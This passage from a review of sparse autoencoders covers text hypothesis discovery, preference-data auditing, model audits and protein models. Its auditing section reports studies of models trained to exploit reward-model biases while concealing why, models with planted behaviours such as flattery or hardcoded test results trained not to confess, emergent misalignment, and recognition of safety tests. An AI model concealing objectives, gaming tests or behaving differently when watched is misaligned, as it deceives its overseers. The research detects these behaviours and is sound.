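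It starts by training a TopK SAE on the headlines' embeddings, without using the clicks. Around a thousand latents are enough, because the SAE only has to cover one kind of text. The next step selects latents that predict the outcome, using a regression that minimises

(1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − Σᵢ θᵢ zₙᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

where yₙ is the outcome for text n, zₙᵢ the strength of latent i on that text and θᵢ the weight of the latent. (For yes-or-no outcomes, a classification loss replaces the squared error.) The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the program adjusts λ until the desired number of latents is left, usually 20.

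GPT-4o then labels these latents. For each one, it reads ten texts on which the latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the label that best separates another 200 texts becomes a hypothesis.

To test the labels, Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark which ones applied to each of a set of texts that hadn't been used in any of the three steps. They then ran a regression on these marks to see which labels still predicted the outcome after controlling for the others.

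The SAE has no part in this test. A latent that misses some examples of its concept, as in feature absorption, can therefore still lead to a correct hypothesis, because GPT-4o-mini applies the label to every text. But the label has to match the latent fairly well. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Movva and colleagues prove that

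| S(label) − S(latent) | ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(no label), P(no latent))

Precision is how often the latent fires when the label applies, and recall is how often the label applies when the latent fires. The denominator is the share of texts without the label or the share without the latent, whichever is smaller. If a latent fires on a tenth of the texts and has an S of 0.12, a label with precision and recall of 0.95 must have an S of at least 0.12 − 0.05/0.9, or about 0.064. If precision and recall are only 0.8, the permitted difference grows to 0.22, so the bound guarantees nothing. With labels of ordinary quality, only the test on held-out text can show whether a hypothesis is right.

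### More findings at a lower cost

Movva and colleagues first tried tasks with known answers. In one, they marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, and the method had to recover the topics. It got two exactly right, and its other three answers were slightly too narrow or too broad. For example, it answered New York State highways when the topic was roads in the Northeast. Across three such tasks, it beat every baseline on eight of nine measures.

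They then used three real datasets. One contained pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had shown each visitor one of the two at random. The others were Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the 2005 to 2007 US Congress, labelled with the speaker's party. They compared their method with three baselines. BERTopic, a topic model, groups texts with similar embeddings, and a language model names the groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, and a language model labels the network's units. HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses based on labelled examples, then uses the examples those hypotheses get wrong to generate new hypotheses.

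Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant on held-out text, after a correction for testing 20 at once, and what each method cost to run on the speeches at January 2025 prices.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
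| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

In total, 45 of the SAE's 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the baselines. The two expensive methods used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches, because they run a language model on every training text. The SAE method can cost as little as BERTopic if it generates only one label per latent and skips the check, and Movva and colleagues report that it still does better.

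The SAE's lead is much smaller when the measure is how well all 20 hypotheses together predict the outcome. The SAE's AUROC was 0.69 on headlines, compared with 0.66 for the best baseline, and 0.70 on speeches, compared with 0.68. On reviews, HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better. But one of its most predictive hypotheses was that the writer expresses disappointment with the meal, which nearly restates the rating. The SAE found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. Its hypotheses also overlapped less, which helps in a regression because a hypothesis that repeats another adds nothing.

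HypoGeniC had a disadvantage unrelated to its design because it proposed hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o. It used GPT-4o-mini because, by default, it proposes hypotheses with the same model that checks them.

### Surprise in headlines

One of the latents for headlines was strongly active on a headline about people who rescue a dog from a bush and find a big surprise, but only weakly active on one that called the reader's cable package an illusion. GPT-4o labeled it as being about surprise or shock. Held-out headlines that fit this label won their comparisons 16 percentage points more often than those that didn't. But the label's AUROC was only 0.56, because most headlines have nothing to do with surprise and the label can't rank them against one another.

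An earlier study had found that emotionally intense words attract clicks. The SAE's finding is narrower, so an editor can act on it more easily. However, it doesn't show that surprise causes the clicks. Upworthy randomly chose which headline each visitor saw, so the headlines did cause the difference in clicks, but two headlines usually differ in several ways. Testing whether surprise matters would require pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

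Some of the findings were new even though researchers had studied these datasets for years. In an earlier project, a language model proposed five hypotheses about the Upworthy headlines and people checked them. Those five predicted the winning headline with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the SAE's 15 significant hypotheses raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. For the speeches, Movva and colleagues compared their method with a classic list of 300 phrases that distinguish the parties. The list shows that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, but not what they said about them. The corresponding SAE hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies or their practices.

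Later work changes individual steps. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects latents while controlling for factors chosen by the researcher. A political scientist could use this to look for differences between the parties after accounting for the subject of the speech. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE already trained on other text and applies formal statistical tests to many of its concepts.

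### What people reward in a chatbot

Companies train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. This training can teach a chatbot preferences that nobody intended. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) adapted HypotheSAEs to find such preferences in seven public datasets.

They trained each SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, A and B. They also let latents take negative values, so that a latent for emojis is positive if A has more emojis, negative if B has more and zero if neither has any. Only 32 latents were needed per dataset, with an average of four active on each pair. For each latent, they then fitted

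P(A chosen) = σ(α + β z + γ ℓ)

where z is the latent's value, ℓ is how many more words A has than B, and σ converts any number into a probability. Including ℓ matters because people often prefer longer answers, and without it any latent associated with length would appear to matter.

In data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing had the largest effect, lowering a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refused requests were often for harmful content. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, people preferred refusals to answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets may therefore be training on contradictory preferences.

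Some findings need a person to interpret them. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that participants found the subject irrelevant to their questions. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the participants were politically centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

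Movva and colleagues compared their SAE-based method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices, then groups and ranks those principles. They took the top ten findings from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 SAE findings, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both sets into one regression, 34 SAE findings and 21 principles were significant, so each method found something the other missed. On one dataset, eight principles were significant in this joint test, compared with four SAE findings.

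This comparison is less strict than the one for HypotheSAEs. A language model judged which response fitted each principle better, whereas the SAE findings apparently used the latents' own values. A latent's value can contain information that its label leaves out, so a person who only reads the labels may not get all of the SAE's advantage.

None of the principles described LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses. But finding this preference didn't require an SAE. Other researchers prompted language models, grouped the results, and also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety.

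Movva and colleagues also tested whether the finding was useful by reversing the recorded choice on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal latent was strongest and training a reward model, which scores responses, on the corrected data. On a safety test where guessing gives 25%, its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other abilities. The SAE mainly helped by revealing the problem. Once someone knows about it, a language model can also mark the refusals, and Movva and colleagues used one to do so in a separate check.

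### Comparing collections of text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing SAE instead of training a new one for each dataset. It runs texts through a reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records the highest value that each SAE latent reaches in each text. The SAE, from Goodfire, has about 65,000 latents, most of which are already labeled.

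Researchers compared several chatbots by calculating the share of each one's answers on which a latent fires. For each latent, they took the difference between one chatbot's share and the highest share among the others, so 40% against 15% is a difference of 25 percentage points. They relabelled the latents with the largest differences, had a language model summarise them in up to ten hypotheses, and had another model check the hypotheses against every answer. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 points more often than nine other leading models. When asked how many eggs had left a basket in a puzzle that mentioned only a carton, Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch and offered several readings.

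The baselines used a language model to list the differences between pairs of answers, then summarised or grouped those lists. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences, and the language-model methods cost two to eight times as much. The saving is greatest when many chatbots are compared, because the SAE processes each answer only once, while the baselines process the answers again for each comparison.

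Jiang and colleagues also look for properties that occur together unexpectedly. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI = ln[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −ln p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of texts on which latent i fires and p(i, j) the share on which both fire. It is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that in 1,000 texts, 10 are in Croatian, 12 contain emojis, and all 10 Croatian texts are among those 12. The NPMI is then 0.96. Many high scores are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet", so the method discards pairs whose labels have similar meanings.

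Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball in slang, and others gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered these combinations of traits. A language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

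They also applied the method to the training data of Tulu-3, an open chat model. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts often appeared with a latent for hope in the responses, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to write this phrase, even on some programming questions if they had several parts and mentioned a character. The language-model baseline missed the pattern. However, the pattern was not entirely unknown, since the people who built the dataset had described the phrase in their paper as a formatting instruction. Counting repeated phrases would probably also have found it, but wouldn't have shown which prompts trigger it.

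SAE latents can also help find texts by a property instead of by subject. In a search for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself. SAEs generally matched or beat the search baselines, especially on text similar to their training data. Combining the SAE with the best baseline worked better than either alone.

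### Faults in labelled data

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, whose SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, still found the latents useful for checking their data. When they looked for the latents that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have learned this spurious correlation and then missed harmful requests phrased as questions. They weren't sure they would have noticed this using only linear probes, unless they had read the data by hand.

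Kantamneni and colleagues found a different kind of fault in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. So many of the labels were wrong that a single latent predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the labels did. But they could find similar faults by running a trained linear probe over a large amount of ordinary text and reading the passages with the highest scores. With DeepMind's original data, such a probe would probably have revealed the problem by giving extreme scores to questions.

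The probe takes much less compute if nobody has trained an SAE for the reader model. But it combines every cue into one score, so a strong cue may hide weaker ones, whereas SAE latents list them separately. The HypotheSAEs results are indirect evidence that this matters. NLParam, which also explains the units of a network trained to predict the outcome, found about half as many significant patterns as the SAE. Reading the probe's top examples may still be enough to find a single obvious fault.

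### Language models that read the data themselves

These comparisons probably understate what current language models can do. HypotheSAEs was compared with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash because it was cheap, and still used it in the version of their paper published in 2026. They gave it 1,000 texts at a time because it couldn't process more at once. A model that can process more text and reason better about it might reliably find the hidden combinations.

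However, a stronger language model would still be slower and more expensive than an SAE. An SAE computes all its latents for a text in a single pass, while a language model has to evaluate each hypothesis separately or risk missing it. Movva and colleagues estimated that running either of their language-model baselines on all 200,000 restaurant reviews would cost more than $500 and take 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for the SAE. For a few hundred texts, the difference hardly matters, and it is easier to ask a language model directly. For hundreds of thousands, the SAE can narrow the search to a few dozen candidates for a language model to check. Better language models would also improve the SAE approach, since they write and test the labels.

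## Do they help auditors find unexpected behaviour in a model?

SAEs have been more useful for explaining known misbehaviour than for finding misbehaviour that nobody had noticed. In the broadest comparison of auditing tools, from 2026, an AI auditor with an SAE did little better than one that could only chat with the model, while the best prompting tools raised the auditor's success rate by roughly half.

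An audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, ideally before its developer releases it. Like someone exploring a large collection of text, an auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for, and so has no labelled examples for training a probe.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers can only tell whether an audit succeeded if they know what there was to find. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked teams of people to find the hidden behaviour, a test they called an auditing game.

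*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made this model from a small version of Claude. Anthropic first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences without admitting why. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe still has to work out why the model put it there.

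*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Interpretability tools could help an auditor find it, but *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour back to the training data that had caused it.

A human team can play the game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the teams with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. They found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. However, agents with an SAE succeeded only if the SAE's own training data included the documents about the Oxford paper.

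Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have been little more than a complicated search engine. An SAE trained on the incriminating documents can form a latent for reward-model biases. An auditor who looks up the texts that most strongly activate this latent may then find those documents.

For this model, an ordinary search of the right training data might have been enough without an SAE. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a newer agent a search tool for the pretraining data alone, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and mostly searched that data. Searching won't reveal a motive that no document describes, and outsiders who can't see the training data can't use this method.

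### Bad advice and the toxic persona

The most convincing use of SAEs in this area explained a behaviour that was already publicly known. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

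Wang and colleagues ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after this fine-tuning and calculated how much each SAE latent's average strength had increased. The SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on the base model's activations. They then steered with each of the 1,000 latents that had increased most, looking for ones that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and made the fine-tuned models behave when subtracted, while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Ten latents met these criteria.

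The strongest of these latents, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" latent, ranked tenth by increase in activation. In ordinary text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Turning it up made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including one that responds to satirical bad advice.

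These latents suggest an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including ones who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can then reduce the loss by strengthening such a character, which also strengthens its other habits. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which gives this explanation some independent support.

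The latent also worked as a detector. In the set of models that Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected a problem at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the test, but it had become more deceptive, and the latent was more active in it. These results make an early warning plausible, but a developer relying on it would also need to know how often the latent's activation rises during harmless fine-tuning. The models trained on correct advice are only a small sample of such fine-tuning.

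Reversing the misalignment didn't require an SAE. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%.

Steering with the right latent can do almost as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, looks at the latents that became less active after fine-tuning. The latent whose activity fell most normally responds to explanatory, instructional text and, in chats, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's answer. Turning it back up brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. Turning it down in the original model did much less to cause misalignment, so losing the helpful persona doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

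### Would a simpler direction have done?

Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they give no measured comparison. The obvious simpler method is a difference in means. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes one from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. The paper notes that this direction may also reflect differences in content or style, and uses it only to trace the effect through the model.

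Finding a direction like this requires examples of misaligned answers, so it can't reveal a behaviour that nobody has seen. The direction also combines everything that differs between the answers, whereas the SAE separated toxic speech from sarcasm and satire, which gave Wang and colleagues specific hypotheses to test.

But they too started from a known behaviour, and they acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They had prompts that reliably produced the behaviour, a model that could grade it, and a short fine-tuning run that changed little else. In a harder version, they ranked the latents by how much their activation increased on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that brought out the misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent and three of the sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone who read all 100 labels would have come across them, but would have needed another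 way to tell which ones mattered, because the steering test requires a known behaviour to measure.

Prior knowledge can easily influence this step. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later paper that reuses the method, takes the 200 latents with the largest increases in each subject and selects among them by hand, giving priority to labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, deception and mockery. This makes sense for studying emergent misalignment, but an auditor who selected latents this way would miss a problem whose latent had a harmless-sounding label.

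### Names the model knows

SAEs have also helped to explain why a model sometimes invents facts about a person who doesn't exist and sometimes declines to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each latent by

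s = (share of known names on which it fires) − (share of unknown names on which it fires)

and reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown names. To find latents that worked for every type of name, they ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. A latent that scores 0.8 on players but 0.1 on songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four.

The best latent for known names fired on "Michael Jordan", and the best one for unknown names fired on "Michael Joordan". Ferrando and colleagues then used both latents to steer the chat version of the 2B model. Turning up the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Turning up the known-name latent had a weaker effect, but it got the model to give a made-up birth date for a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. These edits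 were very large, about twice the length of the activation itself, so Ferrando and colleagues repeated them with ten random latents to check whether the direction mattered. Steering with the known-name and unknown-name latents had similar but weaker effects in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found part of the mechanism, which involves attention heads that normally copy facts from the last token of a name to other tokens. Steering with the unknown-name latent made these heads attend less to the name's last token, even when the model knew the name. The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse such questions, so chat training seems to have used an existing distinction between known and unknown names.

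This is a real discovery about how the model works, but it didn't come from the SAE alone. Ferrando and colleagues had already divided the names into known and unknown, and could have computed a difference in means from the same division. The SAE's advantage was a single latent that covered all four types of name and could be checked on other text. The method was less impressive at detecting wrong answers. Another latent, active on text about undisclosed or unknown facts, predicted them in a small Gemma chat model with an AUROC of 0.732. A linear probe trained on the same answers would be the natural comparison.

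### Describing activations in sentences

Anthropic, which did much to popularise SAEs, now also uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe activations in sentences instead of latents. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One converts an activation x into a short text, and the other converts the text back into an activation x̂. As in an SAE, training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

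This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on short texts in which Claude, having read a passage, describes what a language model would probably be processing at the end of it. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

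The texts that NLAs produce still contain many false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims recurring on several tokens were more likely to be true. An SAE is less likely to add information that isn't in the activation, because it computes each latent with a simple weighted sum, while an NLA contains a whole language model that could add plausible but false details.

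NLAs also need a lot of compute. Most of the NLA training for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, and an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Running one on every token during a model's training is impractical, but an SAE or a linear probe might need little enough compute for this.

### Checking Claude before release

Anthropic used both methods when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, auditors gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and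 had not planned to deceive.

The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph of SAE latents, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular output. In the graph, latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the calculator's result. The hypothesis therefore came from the NLA, and the SAE helped confirm part of it.

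The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests, since a model that does so may behave better than in real use. Models sometimes mention this in their output, but they might also represent it only internally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to being tested. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1% on real conversations.

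These percentages depend heavily on the rule for flagging a response. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the figures only to compare sets of responses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's measure by steering with vectors from the Opus 4.6 audit, which were not SAE latents. Each vector was the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't. Adding the vectors raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting them lowered it. Someone who knows which concept to look for can therefore get a useful direction from a pair of prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that linear probes might detect unspoken awareness, but they don't compare probes with NLAs.

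### NLAs and SAEs in the same game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared an NLA and an SAE more directly on the hidden-objective model. They trained both on general text that did not include the Oxford documents, and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A run counted as a win only if the agent established that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

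Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably improve the win rate in any condition. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but not agents that searched only the pretraining data, where searching already worked well.

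A win rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit, but an auditor can run an agent many times. If the runs were independent, ten of them would give a 72% to 80% chance of at least one win, compared with at most 26% at the lower rate. Someone would still have to work out which of the ten reports was correct.

The comparison also favours NLAs because the NLA started as a copy of the hidden-objective model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford paper. Its texts sometimes named the paper, and some of this may have come from the NLA's own weights rather than from the activation. This doesn't matter much to a developer, who can copy the model, but it weakens the case that NLAs are better at reading activations. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

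### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Because a tool can do well or badly on one model by luck, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into models in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

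The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. The success rate was 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it was forced to begin its answers with chosen words. All three methods depended on the second model to supply varied inputs, and did no better than chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

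SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, but they made a clear difference in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which had shown latents for AI governance and criticism of government. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from 56 models, and it was one of the 12 they had used to develop their tools. With each of two prompting tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

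In another case, the agent missed a useful clue from the SAE. The model wrote code that cheated by hardcoding the expected test results, and the SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for hardcoded results. A more capable agent, or a person, might have made the connection, so the benchmark partly measures how well Claude Haiku 4.5 uses an SAE.

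It also tests only one way of using an SAE. The agent got a filtered list of the strongest latents on 50 general prompts, but it couldn't compare latents before and after fine-tuning, which is how OpenAI found the toxic persona. A test of that method on these models should also include a comparison of the raw activations, without an SAE. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than prompting did.

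## Have they led to discoveries in biology, medicine and vision?

SAEs have recovered a lot of known biology from scientific models and suggested some new ideas, but lab experiments have not yet confirmed the best-known ones. The closest to a confirmed finding is a possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease, which researchers have tested on only 25 people outside the original study.

Science is a different kind of test because a model trained on proteins or DNA may have learned something that people don't know. As in an audit, there are no labelled examples of the unknown to train a probe on. Labels are scarce even for known biology. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one curated database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 in 2025, because identifying each one takes a lot of laboratory work. Classifiers trained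 on such a database also tend to be biased towards the patterns it already contains.

An SAE learns its latents without labels, but a latent that matches nothing known is hard to judge. It might represent undiscovered biology, a quirk of the training data or a fault in the SAE, so it is at most a hypothesis until someone tests it on new data or in an experiment. A latent that matches a known fact is a rediscovery, which shows that the method can find real patterns but teaches biologists nothing new.

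### Latents that match protein annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. Each SAE used 10,240 latents to represent activations of 320 numbers. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that marks parts of proteins, such as binding sites.

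Many latents were much narrower than the annotations. One fired on just two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside such regions, but it covered only 1.1% of the amino acids in them. Simon and Zou therefore measured recall by region:

precision = share of the amino acids on which the latent fires that belong to the concept

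recall = share of the annotated regions in which the latent fires at least once

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The recombinase latent has an F1 of 1 by this rule and about 0.02 by the usual one. The rule makes sense for checking whether a protein contains a certain region, but a latent with a high score may not show where the region begins and ends. A latent matched a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

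Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. (Neurons here are the individual numbers in the activation, not the MLP neurons that Cammarata studied.) These counts exaggerate the difference because the SAE has 32 times as many units. About 25% of the latents and 14% of the neurons matched a concept. The latents also covered up to 143 different concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. This wider coverage is better evidence for the SAE, although a larger dictionary has more chances to match each concept.

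Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on ESM-2 with its weights shuffled. Hundreds of latents still matched single amino acids, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The concept matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, which is a clearer result than researchers got from SAEs on text models with random weights.

Some of the latents' apparent errors were gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One latent fires on a single position in a pattern called the Nudix box. Every protein that strongly activated it had the Swiss-Prot annotation except one, for which another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif. A second latent exposed a missing annotation for part of an enzyme, and InterPro confirmed this one too. Both are rediscoveries, since InterPro already contained the information. Simon and Zou used a third latent to infer where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. They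 relied on one annotated protein and say that validating the positions would take further work, so this is still a hypothesis.

A linear probe trained on the existing Nudix annotations might have found the same gap, but Simon and Zou compared the SAE only with the neurons and the shuffled model. The case for SAEs is stronger for the more than 80% of latents with no Swiss-Prot label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions for a sample of 1,200 latents, then used them, along with database entries, to predict how strongly each latent would fire on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. So most of these latents follow a pattern that can be described in words, but the pattern may not be biologically important.

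Researchers can also look for biology in these models with simpler methods. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes work on attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information between tokens. In that work, up to 63% of the strongest attention links connected amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. A forum post, *Weird features in protein LLMs*, compares the activations at every pair of positions in a protein. This immediately shows that activations in an alpha helix, a common spiral shape, follow a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids. Someone using an SAE would have to find every latent involved in the pattern. The post describes the methods as complementary, because the comparison can't reliably show how the model represents the pattern.

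### Predicting what a protein does

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters and released InterProt, a tool for viewing the latents. They also trained linear probes on the latents and on the raw activations to predict four properties of a protein: the local shape of its chain, where in the cell it ends up, how much heat it can withstand, and whether hamster cells used in drug production can make it.

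The SAE probes did about as well as the ordinary ones, and in most layers they did better at predicting local shape. This is slightly better than SAE probes have done on text, but these probes could use every latent instead of only 16 or 128. Each latent is also a non-linear function of the activation, so a linear probe on the latents can separate classes that a linear probe on the raw activation can't. A small neural network trained on the raw activations would be a stricter baseline.

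Adams and colleagues were mainly interested in which latents the probes relied on. For proteins found in the cell nucleus, the most important latents responded to nuclear localisation signals, short patterns that allow a protein to enter the nucleus. One fired on a known form of the signal, in which two groups of the amino acids lysine and arginine are separated by about 10 to 12 other amino acids. For secreted proteins, the probe relied on latents for signal peptides, which start secretion. Both kinds of signal were already known, but Adams and colleagues argue that if nobody had known what nuclear localisation signals do, the probe would have provided a strong hypothesis. That seems right, although it is easier to recognise the important latent when you already know the answer.

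The latents also showed where the probes were using shortcuts. Predictions of heat resistance depended heavily on how common certain amino acids were, so comparing the probe with a regression on amino acid counts would show how much the language model adds. In an early layer, the top latent for disordered regions fired at the start of the chain, where many proteins are disordered.

Other latents led to hypotheses. One that helped predict whether a protein sits in a membrane was active mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine, and nobody has explained why. The latent that best predicted failure in hamster cells was active on a site that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Adams and colleagues suggest that proteins with this site may disrupt the cell's metabolism, but they did not test this experimentally.

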